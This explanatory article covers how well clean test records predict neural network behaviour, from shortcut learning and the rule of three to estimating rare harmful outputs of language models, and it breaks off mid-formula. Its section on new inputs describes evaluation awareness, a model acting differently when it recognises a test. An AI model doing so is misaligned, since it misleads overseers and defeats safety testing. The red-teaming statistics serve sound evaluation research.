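# How well clean evaluation records predict the behaviour of neural networks on new inputs

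## What an evaluation record is and what it is asked to predict

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an animal or the next word. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs on a collection of examples are mostly right. A large network contains billions of these numbers, and reading them would tell a person very little about what the network will do. So people judge a finished network mainly by testing it, and the test results are its evaluation record.

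A clean evaluation record contains no failures, or almost none. Developers and their customers commonly treat such a record as a reason to trust the network with new inputs. How good a reason it is depends on how the new inputs relate to the tested ones and on what the network learned in training.

### Training and testing

One of the earliest learning machines already worked on the principle that modern networks use. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, recount how the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron in 1957. The machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each reading by a coefficient, added up the products and sorted the image into one of two classes according to the sign of the sum. Whenever it got an image wrong, it corrected the coefficients. If w stands for the list of coefficients, x for the list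 of readings and y for the right class, written as +1 or −1, the correction in its simplest form is

w ← w + yx

This moves the sum for that image towards the right side. It may also make the answer for another image wrong, so the machine has to keep working through the examples.

Modern networks stack many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The coefficients in the sums are called weights. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For each weight, the training procedure computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The procedure, called gradient descent, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η sets the step size. In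 the common practical form described in *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), the procedure averages the gradients over a few examples, adjusts the weights, and repeats with further small batches until the average loss stops falling.

Low error on the training examples is weak evidence about how a network will do on other inputs, because training adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and a network with enough weights can reduce it by storing the answers. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, calls it a major mistake to build a classifier from all the available samples and then estimate its error on the same samples. Some examples should instead be kept out of training and used to score the network. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Choosing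 the split is harder when data are scarce, because every example in the test set is one fewer to learn from, but a tiny test set gives a worthless estimate. With a single test item, for example, the estimated error rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

### Distributions and failure rates

A distribution is a population of inputs together with their frequencies. Hardt and Recht use the example of all eligible voters in the United States, each with an age, an income and a state of residence. Independent sampling means picking each example separately from the same distribution (often abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). With voters, it would mean choosing each person at random from the whole electorate, including anyone already chosen. Real surveys fall short of this because some people can't be reached and others decline to answer. For many tasks it is hard even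 to say what the population is. Hardt and Recht give the example of taking a random sample of spoken English sentences.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training and test examples, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one.

The failure rate is the probability that the network fails on an input from a stated distribution. The distribution has to be stated, because the same network can have one failure rate on photographs taken by day and quite another on photographs taken at night. Write f for the network, X for a random input, Y for its right answer, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The failure rate is then

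R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where E is the average over the whole distribution. A test on n examples gives only the average over those examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A clean record means that R̂ on the test set is zero or close to it. People want to know R, often for a distribution other than the one the test set was drawn from.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new examples drawn from the same distribution. A network that fails on 1 per cent of its training examples and would fail on 4 per cent of new ones has a gap of three percentage points. A small gap does not by itself make a network useful. As Hardt and Recht point out, a function that always answers 0 has no gap, but it is almost always useless.

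### Clean and uncontaminated

Researchers also use "clean" for a test whose items were absent from the training data, though "uncontaminated" is less ambiguous. A network can still make many errors on an uncontaminated test. The more worrying case is a record that is free of errors because the test was contaminated, like that of a pupil who answers every question correctly after seeing the exam paper the night before.

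An evaluation record can be almost free of errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. That is some thirteen errors in ten thousand images, and the field regards the task as essentially solved. They also give three conditions under which a test score is a valid measure of the expected error: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the items must be independent samples from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Freedom from contamination falls under the first condition, and a test can meet it while failing the other two.

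### Four sorts of new input

Princeton University's course notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* give an invented example that shows most of what an evaluation record involves. Researchers want to predict people's weight from their height, weekly exercise and calorie intake. They pick 200 of a town's 31,000 residents at random, fit a formula to 160 of them and test it on the other 40. The average squared error is 100 in both groups, so a typical prediction misses by about ten pounds. The formula is far simpler than a neural network, but the notes apply the same reasoning to most methods of machine learning.

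The easiest thing to predict from this test is the error on *fresh draws from the same distribution*, such as another randomly chosen resident of Princeton. Like the respondents in an opinion poll, the 40 test subjects may be unrepresentative by chance. The average squared error over all 31,000 residents could be 200, though this is unlikely.

*Rare cases within the distribution* can have consistently bad results even when the average is good. Suppose that a follow-up study finds a squared error of 500 for every resident taller than seven feet. If 31 of the 31,000 residents were that tall and everyone else had an average of 100, the average for the town would be 100.4, so the finding does not contradict the test. The errors may still matter a good deal to the people in that small group.

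*Inputs from a different distribution* include the residents of Timbuktu, about whom a sample of Princetonians gives no direct evidence. They also include the residents of Princeton at a later date. In the notes' example, gaining weight becomes fashionable, so everyone eats more and exercises less. The people are the same, but the frequencies of their habits have changed, and the researchers fitted the formula to the old ones. Such a difference between the inputs tested and the inputs met in use is called distribution shift.

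The remaining sort is *real use that the model can tell from a test*. The weight formula has no counterpart to this, but human behaviour does. A learner driver keeps strictly to the speed limit with an examiner in the car, so the examiner learns little about how the same person will drive alone and late for work. A language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, may have similar cues, because test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained and users' messages often are not. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that someone is testing it.

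Strictly speaking, this is a special case of a different distribution, since test inputs and real inputs from exactly the same distribution could not be told apart. It deserves separate treatment because the difference accompanies testing itself. A tester who is worried about Timbuktu can go there and weigh people, but sending more examiners won't show how someone drives without an examiner in the passenger seat.

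### The cow on the beach

Suppose an engineer trains two networks to tell cows from camels. In every training and test photograph, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One network learns to respond to the animal's shape, and the other to the ground under it. Both classify every test photograph correctly, so their records are identical, and more photographs of this kind would not distinguish them. But if they are shown a cow on a beach, the first network will label it a cow and the second will label it a camel because there is no grass.

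*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of this story as a thought experiment. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and can use to decide. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the training and test data but not in general.

The example depends on every cow standing on grass. If one cow in a hundred stood on sand, the grass detector would miss about ten cows in a test with a thousand, and its record would no longer match the other network's. Real backgrounds are usually related to the object in this imperfect way. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) describes a network that had to name the object in a photograph from the background alone. It was right 14.41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. A network can therefore learn something useful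 from backgrounds, but it could not get a clean record on ordinary photographs from them alone.

The beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial labelling service on three pictures of cows. The service correctly labelled the cow on an alpine pasture. Its top five labels for one seaside picture included no animal, and for the other the closest was "mammal". Three pictures can only illustrate the problem, but the paper also reports error rates on images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A network that classified whole images was wrong on 19.06 per cent of test images from the camera locations it had trained on and 41.04 per cent from new locations. (The paper calls this difference a "generalization gap", but not in the sense defined above, since the new locations are a different distribution.)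 Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the network relied on more than the scenery around the animal.

None of those networks had a clean record. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment that comes closer to the cow story, in which a simple network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to tell them apart: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to the level of random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between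 position and class. It had learned position, which the ordinary test could not reveal because its images kept that link.

### Two kinds of assumption

An evaluation record is a list of inputs and outcomes, and any conclusion about an input not on the list needs a further assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference. When the inference is about new inputs, the assumptions that can support it concern either how the inputs were sampled or what the network learned.

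The sampling assumption is that the test items and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Anyone who can defend this assumption can forecast a network's performance from its test score without knowing how the network works inside. The cow detector and the grass detector get the same forecast, which is correct for both as long as the photographs keep coming from the same pastures and deserts. But the conclusion is narrow. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Underspecification is the condition in which one training procedure can return many networks that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

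Testers can also make the sampling assumption hold for the test without making it hold for later use. The digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that data do not come shuffled in nature. Shuffling also discards information about how the digits vary between writers, which one would want before using the network on a new writer's digits.

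The assumption about learning is that the network relies on a feature that also goes with the right answer in the new inputs. A cow on a beach, for example, still has the shape of a cow but is no longer surrounded by grass. This assumption can support predictions well beyond the tested distribution, but a clean record on that distribution cannot establish it, since the detector that uses shape and the one that uses grass both have clean records. Other evidence is needed, such as knowledge of the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that their star-and-moon network could not have used position if it had been convolutional, a design that applies the same small filters all over the image. The same clean record can therefore support different conclusions depending on the network's design. Whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well is called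 inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues hold that data alone rarely constrain a model sufficiently, and that collecting more data cannot replace assumptions of this sort.

The sampling assumption is enough for fresh draws. It covers people over seven feet or people in Timbuktu only if the tester samples enough of them. Otherwise, the prediction depends on what the formula or the network has learned. If the model can distinguish real use from a test, a further sample does not help, because it is another test. The tester must then either remove the cues that reveal the test or find grounds for believing that the model's behaviour does not depend on them.

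## What a test without failures proves about the failure rate

Suppose a language model answers 300 test questions without a mistake, and the sampling assumption holds for the questions people will later ask. The model may still fail on one question in a thousand, because a model with that failure rate has about a three-in-four chance of answering all 300 correctly. A clean record is therefore compatible with a range of failure rates, and the range shrinks as the test gets longer.

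### The rule of three

A model with failure rate p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 for medical researchers, who often have to interpret trials in which nobody had a particular side effect.

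After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that receives a million requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

The 5 per cent is a convention, and it describes the test. A model with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a model with a clean record has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible the higher rates were before the test. Some papers also give a lower limit and split the 5 per cent equally between the two limits. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this, so after a clean test its upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, and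 its lower limit is always zero.

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate will pass. Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, calls this the probability of false certification in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The paper applies the formula to published collections of harmful requests that developers use to check whether a model refuses. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520.

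| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The entries, from Kaur, are the chances of a clean record. The largest of the eight test collections in that paper has 2,100 items. Testing on a collection of this size can reveal failures in a model that fails once in a hundred prompts, but a model that fails once in ten thousand will usually finish with a clean record.

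### Clean results and single failures

Testers often want to choose between two hypotheses, for example that a new model is as risky as the old one or that it is twice as safe. Write p_u for the failure rate of the riskier model and p_s for that of the safer one. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under each:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when failures are rarer. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, Λ₀ is 0.77, so a tester who started with even odds would be only about 56 per cent confident that the model is the safer one. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same result would make the tester 93 per cent confident.

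One failure in n trials has a likelihood ratio of its own:

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

For failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a single failure favours the riskier model by a factor of 1.54. This is stronger evidence than a clean result, which favours the safer model by a factor of 1.3. As failures become rarer, the factor for a clean result approaches 1 and the factor for a single failure approaches 2.

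Kaur points out that the order reverses when failures are more common. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong when p_u is about 0.13 per cent, and above that the clean result is stronger. At 1 per cent, Kaur puts it at 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. The algebra is right, but the comparison is misleading because a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer model. The two results point in opposite directions only when p_u is below about 0.27 per cent, so a clean result outweighs an opposing failure only between 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the factors are 1.68 for a clean result and 1.19 for a failure.

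The strength of evidence needed to release a model depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and that the tester initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean result then justifies release only if it shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts when the unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of them, 9,204 at 0.1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

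Instead of testing a model on a fixed list of prompts, people or programs can search for inputs that make it fail, which is called red-teaming. Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 90 per cent chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10 per cent chance of breaking a safe one. If it doesn't break the model, that result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If unsafe models fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 per cent, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. But if the campaign also breaks 85 per cent of safe models, its failure to break this one is only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model. A high success rate for attacks therefore doesn't make a test informative unless they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

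These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure them, the tester has to try the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. If the model under test behaves differently because it has recognised a test, the success rate measured on the known unsafe model will overstate the campaign's chance of success against it. A campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the previous answers.

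### Predicting the next run

A user may care less about the failure rate than about whether the model will get through the next month without failing. Bayesian statistics answers this kind of question by starting with a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, which gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same weight. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

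∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the result is just over a half. After 3,000 clean trials there is thus about an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and about a 0.3 per cent chance that the next million will be.

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most finished models, since it gives a failure rate between 90 and 91 per cent the same probability as one below 1 per cent. Changing the prior can change the prediction enormously. Suppose another tester begins with a 50 per cent probability that the model never fails, and spreads the rest uniformly over all failure rates. After n = 3,000 clean trials, this tester's probability that the model never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.97 per cent. The probability that the next million trials will all be clean is then also about 99.97 per cent, compared with 0.3 per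 cent under the uniform prior. Both testers have seen the same record, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

Engineers met this problem in safety-critical software decades ago. A common requirement for the most critical functions of a passenger aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini showed that continuously running software, too, has about a 50 per cent chance of following a failure-free period with another equally long one. They concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates unless the evaluators already had very strong grounds for confidence. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion that year, and also considered systems that run several separately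 written programs and take a vote. Such a system is much more reliable than its parts if the programs fail independently, but showing that they do would again take an impractical amount of testing.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Road accidents in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

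### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and collect a long record in an afternoon. The easiest way to lengthen the record is to repeat the same questions. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question may differ, but they are not independent draws from the distribution of questions. If a tester puts 30 prompts to a model a hundred times each and sees no failures, the record contains 3,000 answers. But if each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

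Real cases lie somewhere in between. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts made from each template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur gives an example from the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 answers in all, and reported problems in four cases. It counted cases by prompt, so readers can't work out how often an individual answer was bad.

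Repeating a prompt more times can reveal failures that a short test misses. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test, collecting five answers to each prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate in both runs (7.50 and 7.54 per cent), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the short run, 16 per cent produced at least one in the longer run. A program trained on the short run's results could partly predict which ones would, and 41 per cent of the tenth of these prompts it picked out failed in the longer run. The safety labels are rough, since the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80 per cent of a sample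 of 200 answers.

An earlier paper by one of the same authors, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), drew a stronger conclusion from four models, with between 20 and 100 answers per prompt. It reported that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of samples before levelling off, so that short tests systematically underestimate the risk. The larger experiment does not support this. When failures are rare, most short runs contain none and so give too low an estimate, while a few give one that is far too high. Over many prompts, these errors tend to cancel out. More samples do, however, raise the chance of seeing at least one failure.

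The rule of three also becomes unreliable when a developer repairs the failures and repeats the same test. Suppose a model fails on three of 300 prompts. The developer trains it on those three until it gets them right, runs the test again and reports 300 clean trials. The rule of three would give a bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. But the training may have fixed only those three prompts and left the failure rate on all others unchanged. The original three failures in 300 support a bound of about 2.6 per cent, and only a fresh sample can show whether the repair helped more widely. Fresh samples can also mislead if the developer keeps drawing them until one is clean. A model with a failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 prompts, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen such tests.

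Choosing the best of many models on one test also makes the winner look better than it is, though by less than one might fear. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a test score can stray from the true failure rate. For one network that the developer fixed before the test, with R its failure rate and R̂ the rate observed in n trials,

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 items and a 5 per cent probability of a misleading score, the margin ε is 1.2 percentage points. For 1,000 networks, all fixed in advance, the probabilities of a misleading score add up to at most 1,000 exp(−2nε²). Keeping that total at 5 per cent widens the margin to only 2.2 points, because the margin depends on the number of networks only through its logarithm. For a clean record, the exact calculation gives much smaller figures. One network with no failures in 10,000 trials has an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on its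 failure rate, or about 3/n (the rule of three). If it was one of 1,000 candidates, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or about 10/n.

The phrase "fixed in advance" is essential. Suppose 1,000 networks guess at random on a test of 10,000 questions with two possible answers each. Their scores will typically be about half a point away from 50 per cent. A developer who sees the scores can keep the answers of every network that got more than half right, reverse the answers of the others, and let all 1,000 vote on each question. The combined network will score about 60 per cent on this test but 50 per cent on new questions, because the developer used the earlier test scores to build it. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues described a safeguard for such adaptive reuse, in which the developer sees a network's test score only if it differs noticeably from the training score, and then only with random noise added.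 Ordinary research seems to do less harm, as researchers who collected a new test set for ImageNet, a heavily reused collection of photographs, found little sign that reuse had inflated scores.

All these calculations apply to the distribution that the test items came from. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and a similar collection with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. On a common measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the users' questions. This shows only that the test prompts are unlike ordinary use. They may be closer to real attackers' prompts, but there is no large public collection of those for comparison. In either case, applying the bounds to real use requires a further assumption about how the test distribution is related to the distribution of real prompts.

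### Failures too rare to observe

Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% of its value takes around ten million trials. Several recent methods are designed to need far fewer. They all use information beyond the count of failures, so each needs an assumption that the rule of three does not.

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how close a model came to failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Another language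 model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes could inflate the results at this scale. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of entirely safe requests would show a "failure" after 10,000 answers. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a single refusal reveals little about how a model will respond to the hundredth or thousandth attempt.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model to make harmful answers common, draw answers from the altered version, and correct for the change. To alter it, they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the average difference, and add some of this difference back while the model is writing. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the altered one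 does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01 per cent of the time and the altered version gives it 20 per cent of the time. In 500 answers from the altered version, the harmful answer appears about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, because the original is 2,000 times less likely to give that answer. The total is therefore about 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 0.01 per cent. In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

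A model's failure rate on one wording of a request may also be a poor guide to its failure rate on another. The experimenters had each request rewritten in 25 ways with roughly the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording.

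The method needs access to the model's weights, and so far its designers have tried it only on small models and single questions. It also depends on the altered version failing in the same ways as the original. The formula is correct on average as long as the altered version can produce every answer the original can. But if the altered version hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer, 500 samples will probably miss that kind, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error.

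Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. They took school arithmetic problems that current models almost always solve and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions per template. Failures were spread very unevenly across these versions. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The procedure first tests random versions to find some failures, then draws the values that occurred in them more often, weighting each draw as in the formula above.

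In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this method for an equally precise estimate. Most gains were much smaller, often between one and five times, and there was hardly any gain where failures were spread widely. The estimates could still separate models that an ordinary test would rank as equal. On one template, two models were both right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but one failed on 0.0254 per cent of the versions and the other on 0.0614 per cent. These rates give every version of the template equal weight and are based on a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes many of the random errors that a user would see in a single answer.

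Both kinds of importance sampling need failures to learn from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures before any have occurred. For each prompt in a test they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that this prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. None of the prompts may have produced it yet, but some will have come closer than others. The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score

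ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line. The forecaster fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. To predict the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts, one reads off the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, and the forecasters compared their predictions with the results from the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low, and so understated the danger, 34 per cent of the time. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful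 sentence, although a model could express the same information in many other ways.

The forecasts also assume that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new applications for it. They did not check whether the straight line holds beyond 500,000 prompts, and a popular service receives billions. The method can therefore extend a test's results to a longer period of the same use, provided that no new kind of failure appears further out in the tail.

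Nazeri and colleagues looked for a guarantee that needs no such extrapolation. They treat the possible answers to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a word or part of a word and has a known probability. Their program explores the branches most likely to lead to a harmful answer and adds up the probabilities of those that do. Since it never explores the whole tree, the total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. When they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and put the probability between 0 and 5.2 per cent. With the same amount of computation, the tree search showed that it was at least 0.00004 per cent. That bound is certain, apart from any errors by the program that labels answers as harmful. But because it is only a lower bound, and only for a single prompt, it can prove that a model sometimes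 fails but not that the model is safe.

Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies, so they can't use any of the methods that look inside it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviour occurs from replies alone. They start with a batch of random prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme replies. Then they generate variations on these prompts, keep the most extreme again, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth, the remaining prompts represent about one in a thousand of the original distribution. They used this method to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies, in some cases with only 200 prompts.

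To multiply the probabilities, however, they need a distribution of prompts that they can describe exactly. Nobody has such a description of what users type, so they construct a distribution. A computer draws random numbers and uses another language model's vocabulary to convert them into a string of words and word fragments, which need not resemble anything a person would write. When Eshra and colleagues used a different language model for the conversion, the estimated probabilities changed substantially, and they advise against reading the figures as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

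## Capacity accounts of generalisation

A network's success rate on a test supports a forecast for new inputs drawn from the same distribution, whatever the network has learned. Learning theorists have tried to explain, from the network and its training data alone, why success on training examples should carry over to unseen ones. Most of their explanations start from capacity, the number of different labellings of the data that a class of networks can fit.

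### No free lunch

Without some assumption about the task, success on seen inputs implies nothing about unseen ones. David Wolpert proved a version of this, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Suppose a task has eight possible inputs, each with a right answer of 0 or 1, and a network has answered six of them correctly. Four rules agree with those six answers, because the other two inputs could have the answers 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the network predicts for the seventh input, the prediction is right under two of the four rules and wrong under the other two. This is true whether the six known answers came from training or from a test. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen inputs over all possible two-answer tasks.

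This is consistent with the rule of three. If the right answers were drawn at random from all possible rules, a network would get each new test question right half the time and would almost never get 300 right in a row. Such a run is therefore good evidence that the task's answers were not drawn that way.

Goldblum and colleagues reply to the theorem by arguing that real tasks have structure, which they measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. The chance that a random string of bits has a program even 100 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 10²⁹. A trained network can compress real labels, however, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to record. A label predicted with 99 per cent confidence takes about 0.015 bits, whereas naming one of ten classes takes 3.3. Goldblum and colleagues compressed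 the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and of several other data sets in this way. The total was far shorter than a plain list of labels, even after they added the size of the network itself.

One reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real tasks have structure, so the theorem averages over tasks that hardly ever occur. This reply rests on an assumption about the world, and it works only for learners whose inductive biases suit that structure. It also doesn't determine which regularity a learner will use. "Cows have this shape" and "cows stand on grass" would both compress the labels of the cow and camel photographs.

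### Uniform convergence

A developer who chooses the best of 1,000 networks fixed in advance can account for that choice by slightly widening the margin of error, but training chooses from a practically unlimited number of networks. In the 1970s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to account for this too, by counting the different ways a class of functions can label a sample instead of counting the functions themselves.

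The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways if the points are not in a row. They cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, the generalisation gap is at most a constant times √(d ln n / n), with high probability.

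In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that if the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample will make the training error close to the true error for every function in the class at once. This uniform convergence therefore covers whichever function training selects. They also warn against equating capacity with the number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because α can be chosen to make the curve pass above or below any number of suitably placed points, in any combination.

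Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual training inputs. It replaces the labels with coin tosses and asks how well the best function in the class can match them:

R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

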